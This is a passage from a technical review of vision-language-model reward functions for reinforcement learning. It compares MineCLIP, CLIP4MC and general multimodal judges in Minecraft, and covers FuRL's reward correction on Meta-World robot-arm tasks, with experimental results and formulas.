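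GPT-4o averaged 84.0 on the same pairs. It first wrote criteria for each task, then received frames from across the whole recording. Its training data probably included much Minecraft material, but no one had retrained it specifically on gameplay clips. Evidently, a more capable general model can judge Minecraft better than a small specialized one, at least with good instructions.

### MineCLIP as judge of its own agents

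The comparison of agents on the creative tasks used MineCLIP's attention version to judge success, but the same model had also supplied the reward for some of the agents. An agent that learned to get a high score without completing the task would therefore have been counted as successful. The CLIP-rewarded agents were not trained to raise MineCLIP's scores, so the comparison unfairly favors the MineCLIP-rewarded agents.

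The high agreement with people makes this less worrying but does not rule it out, because people assembled the 200 test attempts per task before anyone knew what kinds of mistakes a trained agent might exploit. If people had judged a sample of attempts from each type of agent, without knowing which reward it had learned from, they would have avoided the problem. The eight tasks with exact tests do not have this weakness, because the simulator checks whether the agent has obtained the milk or killed the spider.

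### Style, objects, words and motion

The training videos contained flat, blocky graphics, creatures such as endermen that exist only in the game, spoken terms such as "Nether portal", and the movement of a player's view while walking, digging and fighting. Training on any of these could have improved the reward.

Jiang and Lu found evidence that some of the trouble depends on the object. They collected Minecraft screenshots from the web and tested Grounded SAM, a general tool for detecting objects from a text description, along with a version of MineCLIP that they had adapted to locate objects:

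| Object | Found by Grounded SAM | Found by adapted MineCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Pigs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cows | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Flowers | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Horses | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Sheep | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Mushroom cows | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All objects | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Jiang and Lu attribute Grounded SAM's failures to the difference between Minecraft and the real world. Graphics alone probably don't explain them, because Grounded SAM didn't have the same trouble with pigs and trees. The mushroom cow, a red animal with mushrooms on its back, is also an unfamiliar object. These results are only a hint about why CLIP failed, because the sample is tiny and Grounded SAM is a different model.

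Unmodified CLIP can also handle video games fairly well. *CLIP meets GamePhysics* (2022) used it to search 6,192 gameplay videos from eight games with different visual styles. Across 44 descriptions of glitches, the average accuracy within the top five results was 66%. This search resembles a reward in that the model ranks many videos by how well they match one text. However, a search needs only a few good results at the top, while an agent needs useful scores in almost every state it visits.

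An agent learning with PPO tends to switch rapidly between movements, which makes its video shaky. MineCLIP had learned from videos of people, who mostly play smoothly, and its developers report that the reward became much worse on jerky footage. They added a penalty for abrupt changes in the agent's behavior. The error came from unfamiliar motion, since the graphics and objects had not changed.

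Two experiments could separate these influences. The first would change only the graphics, using one of the existing modifications that make Minecraft look more realistic. Researchers could record the same attempts with and without the modification, then score both recordings with unmodified CLIP. The blocks and animals would keep their shapes, so researchers could attribute any improvement to a smaller rendering gap.

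The second is to leave some objects out of the training data. The code page for MineDojo's *MineCLIP* provides the larger collection of clips, sorted by keyword, from which the developers drew the 640,000. Researchers could train a new model without the clips about cows and use it to reward cow hunting. If the reward still worked, general familiarity with the game would be enough. Some cows would still appear in the background of other clips, but the descriptions of those clips wouldn't mention them.

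MineCLIP still made some detail errors despite its in-domain training. Jiang and Lu compared its reward with the agent's distance from the target animal, using 10,000 steps per task. A reward that always rises as the agent gets closer would have a rank correlation of −1 with distance. MineCLIP's was −0.37 for cows, −0.46 for pigs, −0.54 for chickens and −0.59 for sheep. The reward therefore tended to rise as the agent approached, but not reliably enough to prevent the agent from staring at the animal from afar. Players rarely mention how far away an animal is, so the transcripts gave MineCLIP little training signal about distance.

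Jiang and Lu calculated their own reward with the adapted MineCLIP, without further training on images. The reward increased with the size of the animal in the image and its closeness to the center. It had correlations between −0.70 and −0.84, and their agents hunted cows in 71.3% of episodes. The model already had the information needed to guide the agent, but its overall match with the sentence did not use that information well.

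### The difference between YouTube and the simulator

MineCLIP's training images still differed from the simulator's. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minecraft videos on the web can include the player's face, channel logos, watermarks and other additions. Some videos come from game consoles, and others show modes of the game with different rules. To train an agent to imitate players, Baker and colleagues started with about 270,000 hours of video and kept only 70,000.

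To find suitable footage, the MineCLIP researchers had workers label 8,800 frames and trained a simple classifier on features from an unmodified CLIP model. They also discarded clean footage from the wrong game mode, so not all of the 200,000 hours they left out look different from the simulator.

MineCLIP's developers took no special steps to adapt the model to simulator frames, apart from randomly cropping and resizing the training images. They conclude that it gives useful rewards despite the difference between simulator frames and the training videos, and the agents' results support this. They do not estimate how much the difference reduced accuracy. Baker and colleagues expected that a large enough model with enough data could also learn from the unfiltered footage, but filtered it mainly to keep the project simple and save computing power.

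The frames may also differ in timing. MineCLIP's training used 16 frames spread evenly over a clip of 8 to 16 seconds, so they were half a second to a second apart. During an agent's training, the window contains its latest 16 steps. Minecraft normally updates 20 times per second, so if each step is one update, the window covers only 0.8 seconds. A training clip could show a player walking up to a cow, but 0.8 seconds of the same walk would show hardly any movement. The average version ignores the order of the frames, so it might be affected less than the attention version.

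*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which describes an agent called DECKARD, averaged MineCLIP's score over 50 steps before using it as a reward.

### A world that people film and narrate

MineCLIP was possible because so many people play Minecraft and talk about it online. The game has more than 100 million active players, according to MineDojo's project page. Baker and colleagues also chose Minecraft partly because of the supply of videos. Hardly any simulator used in robotics has an audience like that, so there aren't thousands of hours of online commentary for tasks such as making a humanoid kneel in MuJoCo.

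The designer of a less popular simulator would have to record videos and write the descriptions. A program could generate some of the descriptions from the simulator's internal state, including details that players leave out, such as the distance to an object. But if the program can tell how close the agent is to the goal, the designer could often use that information as the reward instead of using a VLM. In-domain training would then be most useful for goals that are easy to recognize on screen but hard to define in code. FuRL instead adjusts the reward with the agent's own attempts, so it does not need narrated videos.

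Researchers still use MineCLIP as a baseline. *FOUNDER* (2025) used the original reward formula, which subtracts the probability of a correct random guess, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) used the attention version of MineCLIP.

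## Later reward models for Minecraft

MineCLIP was trained on Minecraft footage, but its rewards still misled agents. Researchers who studied the remaining errors mostly blamed transcripts that did not match what was on screen and scores that hardly changed as the agent made progress, rather than the game's graphics. CLIP4MC, a 2023 successor, addressed both problems and raised the success rate at hunting pigs from 1.5% to 30.6%. Some newer methods replace MineCLIP's score with the judgments of general multimodal models, which have agreed with people more often.

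### Transcripts that did not match the picture

*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, the paper that introduced CLIP4MC, reports that most of the YouTube videos contain irrelevant material and that the narration often does not fit what is on screen. MineCLIP's developers had not published their selection of 640,000 clips, so the CLIP4MC team built a new set of the same size in four steps:

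1. They transcribed the audio again with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and added punctuation to get complete sentences.
2. They kept passages that named things in the game, as MineCLIP's developers had done.
3. They cut a 16-second clip around each passage, split it into three segments where the scene changed, and kept the segment with the highest MineCLIP score.
4. They kept the best half of 1.28 million pairs. Clips in which the named object looked large came first, and MineCLIP's overall score decided the remaining places.

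To estimate an object's size, they changed MineCLIP's image encoder to produce a vector for each small patch of the frame. They compared these vectors with the names of the game's objects and drew a box around the largest connected group of patches that matched the right name. The method needed no further training.

MineCLIP therefore helped filter the data for its successor. This filtering works only if MineCLIP's scores are right most of the time, and any bad pair it rates highly will stay in the data.

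The team tested the cleaning by training MineCLIP's architecture on different sets of clips. The resulting agents hunted cows successfully in 4.0% of episodes with 640,000 random clips from the original database, and in 17.3% with the cleaned set. The 17.3% figure has a standard error of 10.6 points, so this is weak evidence that the cleaning helped.

Better matching of clips and transcripts did not necessarily mean a better reward. Without the filter for object size, the model was slightly better at finding the right transcript for a clip (12.7% against 12.4%), but its agents hunted cows less often, in 12.1% of episodes. Both differences are small, though there is good reason to expect such a conflict, because "hunt a cow" describes a clip of a distant cow about as well as a clip of a near one.

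### A higher score for a closer target

The CLIP4MC paper found that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view. The paper assumed that an agent usually gets closer to its target as it makes progress, so the target's size in the image could be used to estimate progress.

They first gave clips with small targets less weight in training. This failed because the model still learned to separate the true pairs from the false ones. Instead, they sometimes replaced the clip in a true pair with a random clip from the same batch. If the target fills a share $a$ of the frame, the probability of a swap is

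$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{a}{0.02},\ 0\right).$$

A cow that fills 1% of the frame is swapped with a probability of 0.25, and one that fills 2% or more is never swapped. So the model learns to give lower scores to small, distant targets. The 0.5 limit on the probability keeps the swaps from erasing the distinction between right and wrong pairs.

In 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the reward's correlation with the logarithm of the cow's size was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP. CLIP4MC's training used the same method of estimating size, so this mainly confirms that the new objective had its intended effect, and the agents' success is a better test.

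The team trained agents with plain PPO for a million steps, using four random seeds per task. Every agent also received a reward of 100 for completing the task.

| Task | Official MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Fight a spider | 82.7% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
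| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

Most of the improvement is in hunting. A hunted animal runs away after the first hit, so the agent has to chase it and needs a reward that rises as it catches up. Milking requires only one successful approach, and the official model was already good enough for that.

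CLIP4MC's advantage over the official model is well beyond the standard errors for cows, pigs and chickens, but not for sheep. The effects of the swaps and the cleaner data are harder to separate, because the agents with cleaned data alone varied so much between seeds. Except perhaps for cows, chance could explain their difference from either of the other groups.

With the official MineCLIP reward, an agent trained to hunt chickens tended to stare at the sky. The CLIP4MC paper attributes this to training transcripts that didn't match their video clips. Even if that explanation is wrong, unfamiliar rendering is an unlikely cause, since Minecraft's sky must have appeared in an enormous number of training clips.

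Target size is only a rough substitute for progress. Once the cow fills 2% of the frame, the swaps no longer distinguish approaching it from standing still, or standing still from attacking. Some tasks also have no target to measure, such as digging a hole, which the agent cannot see before digging it. On the digging task, the agent trained with CLIP4MC earned less MineCLIP reward than one trained with MineCLIP, but much more than an agent acting at random.

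### How DECKARD filtered the MineCLIP score

DECKARD, the agent in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep*, learns to collect materials and craft items. A language model predicts which items it needs, and the agent learns a separate skill for each material it has to collect. Its developers left MineCLIP unchanged and processed the score instead. If $\bar{c}_t$ is the average score over the latest 50 steps, the reward is

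$$r_t = 0.005 \cdot \max(\bar{c}_t - 21,\ 0),$$

but the agent receives it only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. A smoothed score of 25 gives 0.005 × (25 − 21) = 0.02. Obtaining the item gives a reward of 1.

Here is an invented episode in which the agent has to collect wood:

| Situation | Smoothed score | New maximum above 21 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grass | 19 | no | 0 |
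| A tree comes into view | 23 | yes | 0.01 |
| The agent turns away | 20 | no | 0 |
| The agent turns back | 23 | no | 0 |
| The agent reaches the tree | 25 | yes | 0.02 |
| The agent stands still | 25 | no | 0 |

Averaging reduces brief spikes, such as those from a sudden camera movement, so a jump of 10 points in a single step raises the average by only 0.2. Subtracting 21 and setting negative values to zero removes the reward for frames that match the text only weakly, as almost any view of the game might. Multiplying by 0.005 keeps errors small compared with the reward for the item.

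Rewarding the agent only when the score reaches a new maximum stops it from gaining more reward by staring at a tree or by repeatedly turning away and back. It would also limit the damage from a view of the sky that scores misleadingly high, because the agent could collect reward only while the score was rising. However, none of these steps can correct a score that is higher for the sky than for the target.

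The filter can also give more reward than the example suggests. If the raw score jumps from 21 to 25 and stays there, the average climbs by 0.08 per step for 50 steps. If "new maximum" refers to the average, which is unclear from the description, the agent receives a reward at each of these steps, totaling 0.51, about half the reward for the item itself.

The DECKARD paper does not compare the filtered score with the raw one, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The agent also started from a model that had learned to play from videos, and it practiced each skill in a world where the item was nearby.

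### Rewarding distant targets

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, used MineCLIP to look for distant targets. They moved a small box across the current frame and, at each position, made a 16-frame clip that zoomed in on the box, as if the agent were walking toward it. MineCLIP scored each clip against the goal text. The scores formed a map of promising places, and the agent got a higher reward when these places were near the center of its view.

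Computing the map this way takes too long to do at every step, so Li and colleagues trained a faster network to predict it. They added the new reward to MineCLIP's ordinary one, and removing the new reward slowed learning, especially early in training. MineCLIP could therefore provide useful information about a distant tree, even though its score for the ordinary view gave the agent too little guidance. The method still needs the target to be somewhere in view.

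### General models as judges of Minecraft play

In *MCU*, the comparison with expert players in which GPT-4o did much better than MineCLIP, Zheng and colleagues also tested two smaller multimodal models. MiniCPM is a general model, while *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) describes one with additional training on Minecraft knowledge and gameplay. The table gives their F1 scores for choosing the better of two recordings:

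| Judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

JARVIS-VLA judged crafting and mining better than GPT-4o did, so training on the game may still help with some tasks, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Zheng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's weaker result on crafting to small details the judge has to notice.

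When GPT-4o rated single recordings for task progress, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, close to the 0.83 between human raters. But GPT-4o rated finished recordings, using one frame in 30, whereas a training reward has to be available during play.

*VLM-AR3L* (2026) turns such judgments into a reward. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of frames from the agent's experience and picks the one that better fits the goal. Its answers train two small networks, one that scores single frames and one that checks whether the current frame is better or worse than the one 16 steps earlier. Both train on the game's own images, so this is also in-domain training, but the labels come from a general model instead of YouTube narration.

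The researchers tested the judges on 100 pairs of frames per task, where guessing would be right half the time. Gemini was right in 76% to 82% of pairs, unmodified CLIP in 50% to 64%, and MineCLIP in 39% to 56%. They then trained agents:

| Task | CLIP | MineCLIP | Networks trained on Gemini's answers | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 59% | 11% | 85% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 31% | 95% | 37% |
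| Shear a sheep | 40% | 20% | 70% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 2% | 9% | 52% | 15% |

Here unmodified CLIP did better than MineCLIP on three of the four tasks, the reverse of the original result. The researchers used MineCLIP's raw score at every step, without subtracting the probability of a correct guess, although the original experiments had shown how much the formula matters. They also left out self-imitation, and each number comes from only 15 episodes. The reversal therefore does not show that training on Minecraft made the reward worse. For the pairs of frames, the paper does not explain how MineCLIP, which normally scores 16-frame clips, handled single images.

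The wording of the question greatly affected the general models' accuracy. Phi-3.5, a small multimodal model, judged 90% of the cow-milking pairs correctly when it had to answer yes or no, but 58% when it had to name the better image and could also answer "unsure". Both questions used the same images, so rendering cannot explain the difference.

Speed is another obstacle. On one consumer graphics card, MineCLIP took 0.02 seconds per query and Phi-3.5 took 0.38. At one query per step, a million steps would take about 5.6 hours with MineCLIP and 4.4 days with Phi-3.5. Training the small networks needed about a twentieth as many queries as querying Phi-3.5 at every step, and it produced better agents.

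*FOUNDER* (2025) uses the game's images without narration or labels. It trains a network called a world model on recorded play to predict how the game will continue. It then converts the goal's vector from InternVideo2, a general video-language model, into a state of the world model. The agent's reward depends on how many steps away that state appears to be. FOUNDER matched or beat a MineCLIP-based agent on three of five tasks, but the two agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

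### What training on Minecraft repaired

MineCLIP's image encoder has remained more useful than its reward. All the Minecraft agents in *VLM-AR3L*, including those trained on Gemini's answers, used the encoder to process the game's images. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) also uses a MineCLIP encoder to extract features from Minecraft frames, but doesn't use a MineCLIP reward. The CLIP4MC team was able to locate animals with MineCLIP without retraining it. Training on gameplay thus seems to have largely solved the problem of recognizing the game's objects.

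Training on narrated gameplay footage helped MineCLIP much less with measuring progress, which players rarely narrate, so more such footage would probably not help. CLIP4MC and *VLM-AR3L* both produced better agents than MineCLIP without changing the game's graphics. Minecraft's appearance could still cause some of MineCLIP's remaining errors, but no one appears to have tested this.

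## FuRL, which corrects the reward during the agent's training

Researchers can also correct a VLM's reward while the agent is learning from it, without collecting training footage in advance. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this using a simulated robot arm's own successes and failures. Average success on ten tasks rose from 28% to 76%, although more than half of the improvement came from a second agent that helped with exploration. Fu and colleagues attribute the original reward's errors to the difference between the VLM's training data and the simulator, but they never changed the rendering, and the errors they describe look more like detail errors than style errors. FuRL also requires a signal that the agent has succeeded, which a zero-shot reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

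### A reward that loses track of progress

The ten tasks come from Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks that Sontakke and colleagues used to test their video-based reward. The VLM is LIV, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like CLIP, it turns images and text into comparable vectors, but its developers designed it for robot control.

Fu and colleagues calculated the reward along an expert's successful attempt to press a button. This reward, the cosine similarity with the text "press a button from the top", followed the expert's progress only loosely. In another comparison, the expert's rewards overlapped heavily with those of a half-trained agent that never succeeded. Some of that agent's frames were false positives, scoring at least as high as the frames in which the expert succeeded.

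Agents trained on this reward got stuck. In the door task, the arm moved to where the gripper should be once the door is open, without touching the handle. In the window task, it moved close to the window but also missed the handle. The paper is inconsistent about whether these agents also received the sparse reward. This makes no difference for the door task, because the agent never succeeded, so the sparse reward never changed.

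Fu and colleagues call such rewards fuzzy, meaning that they capture roughly what the task involves but get some of the details wrong.

### Learning from successes and failures

FuRL leaves the VLM unchanged and adds two small networks, one after the image encoder and one after the text encoder. Each has two layers and turns the encoder's vector into a new vector of 64 numbers. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two new vectors. Training only the small networks, which Fu and colleagues call reward alignment, takes far less computing power than retraining the VLM.

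The networks learn from pairs of frames in which one frame should score higher than the other. The loss for a pair is

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}} + \delta\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a margin of 0.10. Suppose a frame from a failed attempt scores 0.30 and a frame from a successful attempt scores 0.28. The loss is 0.30 − 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.12, so training lowers the first score and raises the second. If they reach 0.20 and 0.32, the sum is −0.02 and the loss is 0. The pair then has no further effect.

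FuRL uses two kinds of pairs once the agent has succeeded:

- **Success and failure:** A frame from a successful attempt should score higher than a frame from a failed one.
- **Later and earlier:** Within a successful attempt, each frame should score higher than the frame 10 steps before it.

Each frame in the success-and-failure pairs gets its label from the outcome of the whole attempt, so some labels are misleading. For example, a failed attempt may end with the gripper just short of the handle, which is closer to success than the opening frames of a successful attempt. The later-and-earlier pairs partly correct for this by training the score to rise during a successful attempt.

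The margin also spreads out the scores, which would otherwise stay in a narrow band. If the score rose by 0.10 every 10 steps, it would cover the whole range of a cosine, from −1 to 1, in 200 steps. In a successful trajectory longer than that, the loss cannot reach zero for every pair. This does little harm, since the agent mainly needs the scores to be in the right order.

### Exploration before the first success

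An agent that gets stuck next to a closed door produces no successes to learn from. Until the first success, FuRL compares the frozen VLM's vector for each frame with its vector for a goal image, which shows the completed task. If one frame from a failed attempt is clearly closer to the goal image than another, the networks learn to give the closer frame a higher reward.

This step compares one simulator image with another. An unfamiliar rendering style affects both images, so it may distort this comparison less than it would a comparison between an image and a sentence. Fu and colleagues did not test this.

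FuRL also trains a second agent on the sparse reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the arm, switching after 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and both learn from all the steps either one takes. If the VLM's reward has left the first agent stuck, the second may move the arm out of that position. Once the agents have collected 2,500 frames from successful attempts, the first agent continues alone.

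The size of the rewards helps explain why exploration matters so much. The first agent receives

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{VLM}}.$$

In the experiments, $r_{\text{task}}$ is the sparse reward minus 1, so it is −1 without success and 0 with success. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the VLM can change the reward by at most 0.05 per step. The agent gets at most −0.95 for a step without success and at least −0.05 for a successful one, so a successful step always gets the higher reward, even when the VLM reward is wrong.

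Before the first success, however, the sparse part of the reward is always −1, so only the VLM's part varies. The agent then goes wherever the VLM's score is highest and may never learn that success gives a higher reward.

### Results on the ten tasks

Fu and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with soft actor-critic, using five random seeds per task. The arm received its state as numbers, so only the reward depended on images. With a fixed goal, each trained agent either always succeeded or always failed, and the table gives the share of the five agents that succeeded:

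| Task | Sparse reward only | Sparse and LIV rewards | With alternating exploration | FuRL without goal image | Full FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Push a puck to a goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
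| Reach a position | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a window | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a window | 80% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a puck | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 37% | 28% | 54% | 70% | 76% |

(The 50% for opening a door must be a mistake, since five agents that always succeed or always fail can only give multiples of 20%. Correcting it to 40% or 60% would change the average by one point.)

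Adding the uncorrected LIV reward lowered average success from 37% to 28%. Alternating exploration then raised it by 26 points, and the corrections added another 22. But FuRL did not test two agents that take turns without any VLM reward, so some of the 26 points may come from having two agents explore rather than from the VLM reward.

The goal image made a difference in only three of the 50 training runs, two of them in the pushing task, so its benefit is uncertain.

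No method learned to insert the peg or to pick up and place the puck. Both tasks require the arm to grasp an object and then move it to the right place. Fu and colleagues consider this too difficult to learn from a sparse reward, and the VLM reward did not help enough.

Agents that received only the VLM's reward had a 0% success rate on all ten tasks, with or without Rocamonde and colleagues' goal-baseline regularization. FuRL's agents reached 76%, but they also received the sparse reward, so the difference can't be attributed to the correction alone.

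Zero-shot rewards have worked on some tasks with Meta-World's images, so the 0% doesn't show that they can't. Sontakke and colleagues' agents learned to close a drawer from a video-based reward. In *VLM-AR3L*, agents with an unmodified CLIP reward succeeded in 100% of tests at a soccer task, 67% at sweeping an object into a hole and 33% at opening a drawer. Those tests used the best version of each agent from its training run, while Fu and colleagues tested the final version, which is a stricter standard.

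### Random goals and other models

In the first experiment, the goal stayed in the same position throughout each agent's training. When its position changed from attempt to attempt, average success was 49.8% with the sparse reward alone, 57.4% with alternating exploration and the uncorrected reward, and 64.6% with FuRL. Across five runs, the standard deviation was 7.0 points for alternating exploration and 5.0 points for FuRL. The 7.2-point difference between them is about 1.9 standard errors, so chance could still explain it.

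Much of FuRL's drop came from the pushing task, where success fell from 80% to 6%. The agent had learned to push the object along without grasping it, and the object sometimes fell over and rolled away. The arm also sometimes hid the object or the goal from the camera.

Replacing LIV with CLIP gave similar results. Agents trained with the sparse reward and an uncorrected CLIP reward succeeded in 38% of cases, while the CLIP version of FuRL succeeded in 70%. The two methods differ in both exploration and reward correction, so this comparison does not show how much the correction contributed.

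In a test with camera images instead of state information, FuRL also learned to open a window much faster than the same learning algorithm did with only the sparse reward.

### What the ablations found

Removing any part of FuRL made it worse. Agents did consistently worse without reward correction. Training the networks only before or only after the first success made learning slower or less reliable. Without alternating exploration, agents failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door because they never reached a first success.

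Adding untrained networks with random weights did not help. Average success was 24%, compared with 28% for the plain LIV reward, so the benefit came from training the networks.

Fu and colleagues also tried FuRL without the VLM's pretrained vectors. This version did worse than the full one but better than the sparse reward alone. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the agent learning what its own successes look like, which does not depend on the VLM's knowledge.

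The weight of the VLM's reward had to be small, because a large weight let the inaccurate reward distract the agent from the sparse reward. However, a very small weight could make learning slow or unreliable.

The wording of the goal also affected learning. The agent learned faster with "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" than with "Open a drawer", and the meaningless text "None" usually led to poor results. The longer text names the colors in the simulator's picture, much like Sontakke and colleagues' text for their door task.

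### Whether the correction repairs style errors

Fu and colleagues attribute the inaccurate rewards mainly to a "domain shift" between the VLM's training data and the robot tasks. This shift could produce style, content or detail errors. All their images came from the same simulator with the same rendering, so the experiments cannot distinguish between these three kinds of error.

The failure on the door task looks like a detail error. The arm moved to where it might be after opening a door, but the door was still closed. A model that gives more weight to the arm than to the door could make the same mistake with a photograph.

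The correction is compatible with either explanation. The small networks receive only the VLM's output vectors, so these must already contain much of the information that separates successes from failures. The image encoder evidently picked up this information despite the simulator's rendering. But the rendering could still have caused the encoder to represent it in a way that makes the comparison with the text inaccurate, and a small network could correct that too.

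A test in *VLM-AR3L* suggests that such misreadings can be severe. Given 100 pairs of frames from a drawer-opening task, CLIP picked the frame closer to the goal only 7 times, while guessing would be right about 50 times. If the other 93 answers were wrong choices and not ties, reversing every answer would make CLIP right 93 times. The frames would then contain the necessary information, but CLIP would usually match the text more closely to the frame farther from the goal. Random errors from an unfamiliar style would be more likely to bring the result close to 50.

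Gemini 2.0 Flash got 84 of the same 100 pairs right, and 87 in each of the other two Meta-World tasks. So a capable multimodal model could judge these images well without more realistic rendering. It might do better with realistic images, but no one appears to have tested this.

LIV's results also hint that a lack of robot images in the training data is not the main problem. If it were, LIV, a VLM designed for robot control, should give better rewards than CLIP. But agents trained with the uncorrected LIV reward succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 38% for CLIP. This evidence is weak because the difference is only five of 50 training runs and the two models differ in more than their data.

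Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, found that camera viewpoint may affect CLIP's image vectors more than the task does. They plotted the vectors for images of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints, and the vectors grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. They then rendered 500 images of random arm movements from different viewpoints and used them to train CLIP's image encoder to represent the scene separately from the camera position.

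This training was in-domain, so it may have helped simply by adapting CLIP to Meta-World's look. To check, Zhou and colleagues used the same encoder in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and rendering style. Agents still succeeded at high rates without further training of the encoder, while agents with the original CLIP did much worse. So at least some of the benefit did not depend on Meta-World's particular look. However, both simulators produce artificial-looking images, and the encoder could have adapted to features they share.

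Researchers could test this directly by redrawing the same recorded attempts as photo-like images, as *ENACT* did with household scenes. They could first check whether the uncorrected reward tracks progress better in the realistic version, then train FuRL's networks on each version. If the correction mainly fixes errors caused by rendering style, it should help much less with realistic images.

### The need for a success signal

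In Meta-World, the simulator can check whether the door is open, so FuRL gets its success signal without extra work from the designer. Rocamonde and colleagues had no such test for their kneeling humanoid, so a person had to judge the videos. For a task like that, the designer would have to write a success test before FuRL could correct the reward. Writing a test is often easier than writing a dense reward, but it gives up part of the convenience of describing a goal in a sentence.

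Another VLM might supply the signal. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses a VLM to detect success instead of scoring every state. If FuRL relied on such a detector, false positives could be especially harmful, because the ranking losses would train the reward to favor failed attempts that the detector labeled as successes.

Other methods train the VLM before the agent starts learning. Fu and colleagues say that *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022), for example, retrained the model on a tailored dataset, but Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that leave the VLM unchanged. Retraining in advance requires building a dataset, but the reward can then guide the agent before its first success.

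A recent example is the reward model in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which is built from Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model with 8 billion parameters. Its training videos came from 24 sources, of which 20 show real robots, two show people handling objects and two are simulators. The labels came from the order of the frames, on the assumption that later frames show more progress. FuRL makes the same assumption about frames within a successful attempt.

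The training reduced the average error of the model's progress estimates from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then stayed fixed while robot agents learned from its rewards in ManiSkill3, a simulator that was not among the 24 sources. The agents had already learned to imitate successful behavior, and the rewards improved their performance further. This approach needs no success signal during the agent's training, but an error of 0.3 is still large for a dense reward.

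### Later methods compared with FuRL

Three later methods report better results than FuRL, though none of the comparisons isolates the quality of the reward.

Zhou and colleagues compared MARVL with FuRL on eight Meta-World tasks, using five seeds and the same learning algorithm. In the learning curves, MARVL learned faster and reached higher success rates. But MARVL also divides each task into stages, each with its own description and target image, so its agent receives more information about how to do the task than FuRL's agent does.

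The target images could come from the simulator or an AI image generator. The generated images led to results at least as good as the simulator's frames, although training was less steady. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generated images fit the text better because the generator made them from that text.

They also criticize FuRL's corrected reward for staying negative throughout an expert's attempt. The negative sign matters less than it may seem, because FuRL's losses depend only on differences between scores, and adding a constant to the reward is harmless, at least when attempts are of equal length.

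*LaGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) extends FuRL with written feedback. After each attempt, a small multimodal model describes what went wrong. LaGEA turns the description into a vector and uses it, along with the goal, to reward the agent's next attempts. The extra reward applies only while the agent is failing, and it shrinks as the agent improves.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that LaGEA improved on the best earlier method by 5.3% with fixed goals and 9.0% with random goals on the same ten tasks. If these are relative increases over FuRL's 76% and 64.6%, LaGEA reached about 80% and 70.4%. With five runs per task, the improvement for fixed goals would be two runs out of 50.

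Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, used videos from several viewpoints to learn which states fit the task description. On the two Meta-World tasks for which they had results for both methods, MVR and FuRL almost tied:

| Task | MVR | FuRL |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10% | 6% |
| Close a window | 100% | 100% |

However, MVR's agents had a dense, hand-written reward in this comparison, while FuRL's had only a sparse one. When Luo and colleagues trained MVR with a sparse reward, it scored 0% on pushing but still scored 100% on closing the window.

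On a simulated humanoid, however, MVR scored 919 for standing and 749 for running, while FuRL scored 30 and 13. Luo and colleagues suggest that FuRL found too few successes to correct its reward. They also updated FuRL's networks on a different schedule than usual to save time.

Something else may have gone wrong too, because an agent that received only the hand-written reward scored 577 for standing. That agent used a different learning algorithm from the one in the original FuRL experiments, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, the result suggests that FuRL is unreliable when successes are rare.

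### Corrections without a success signal

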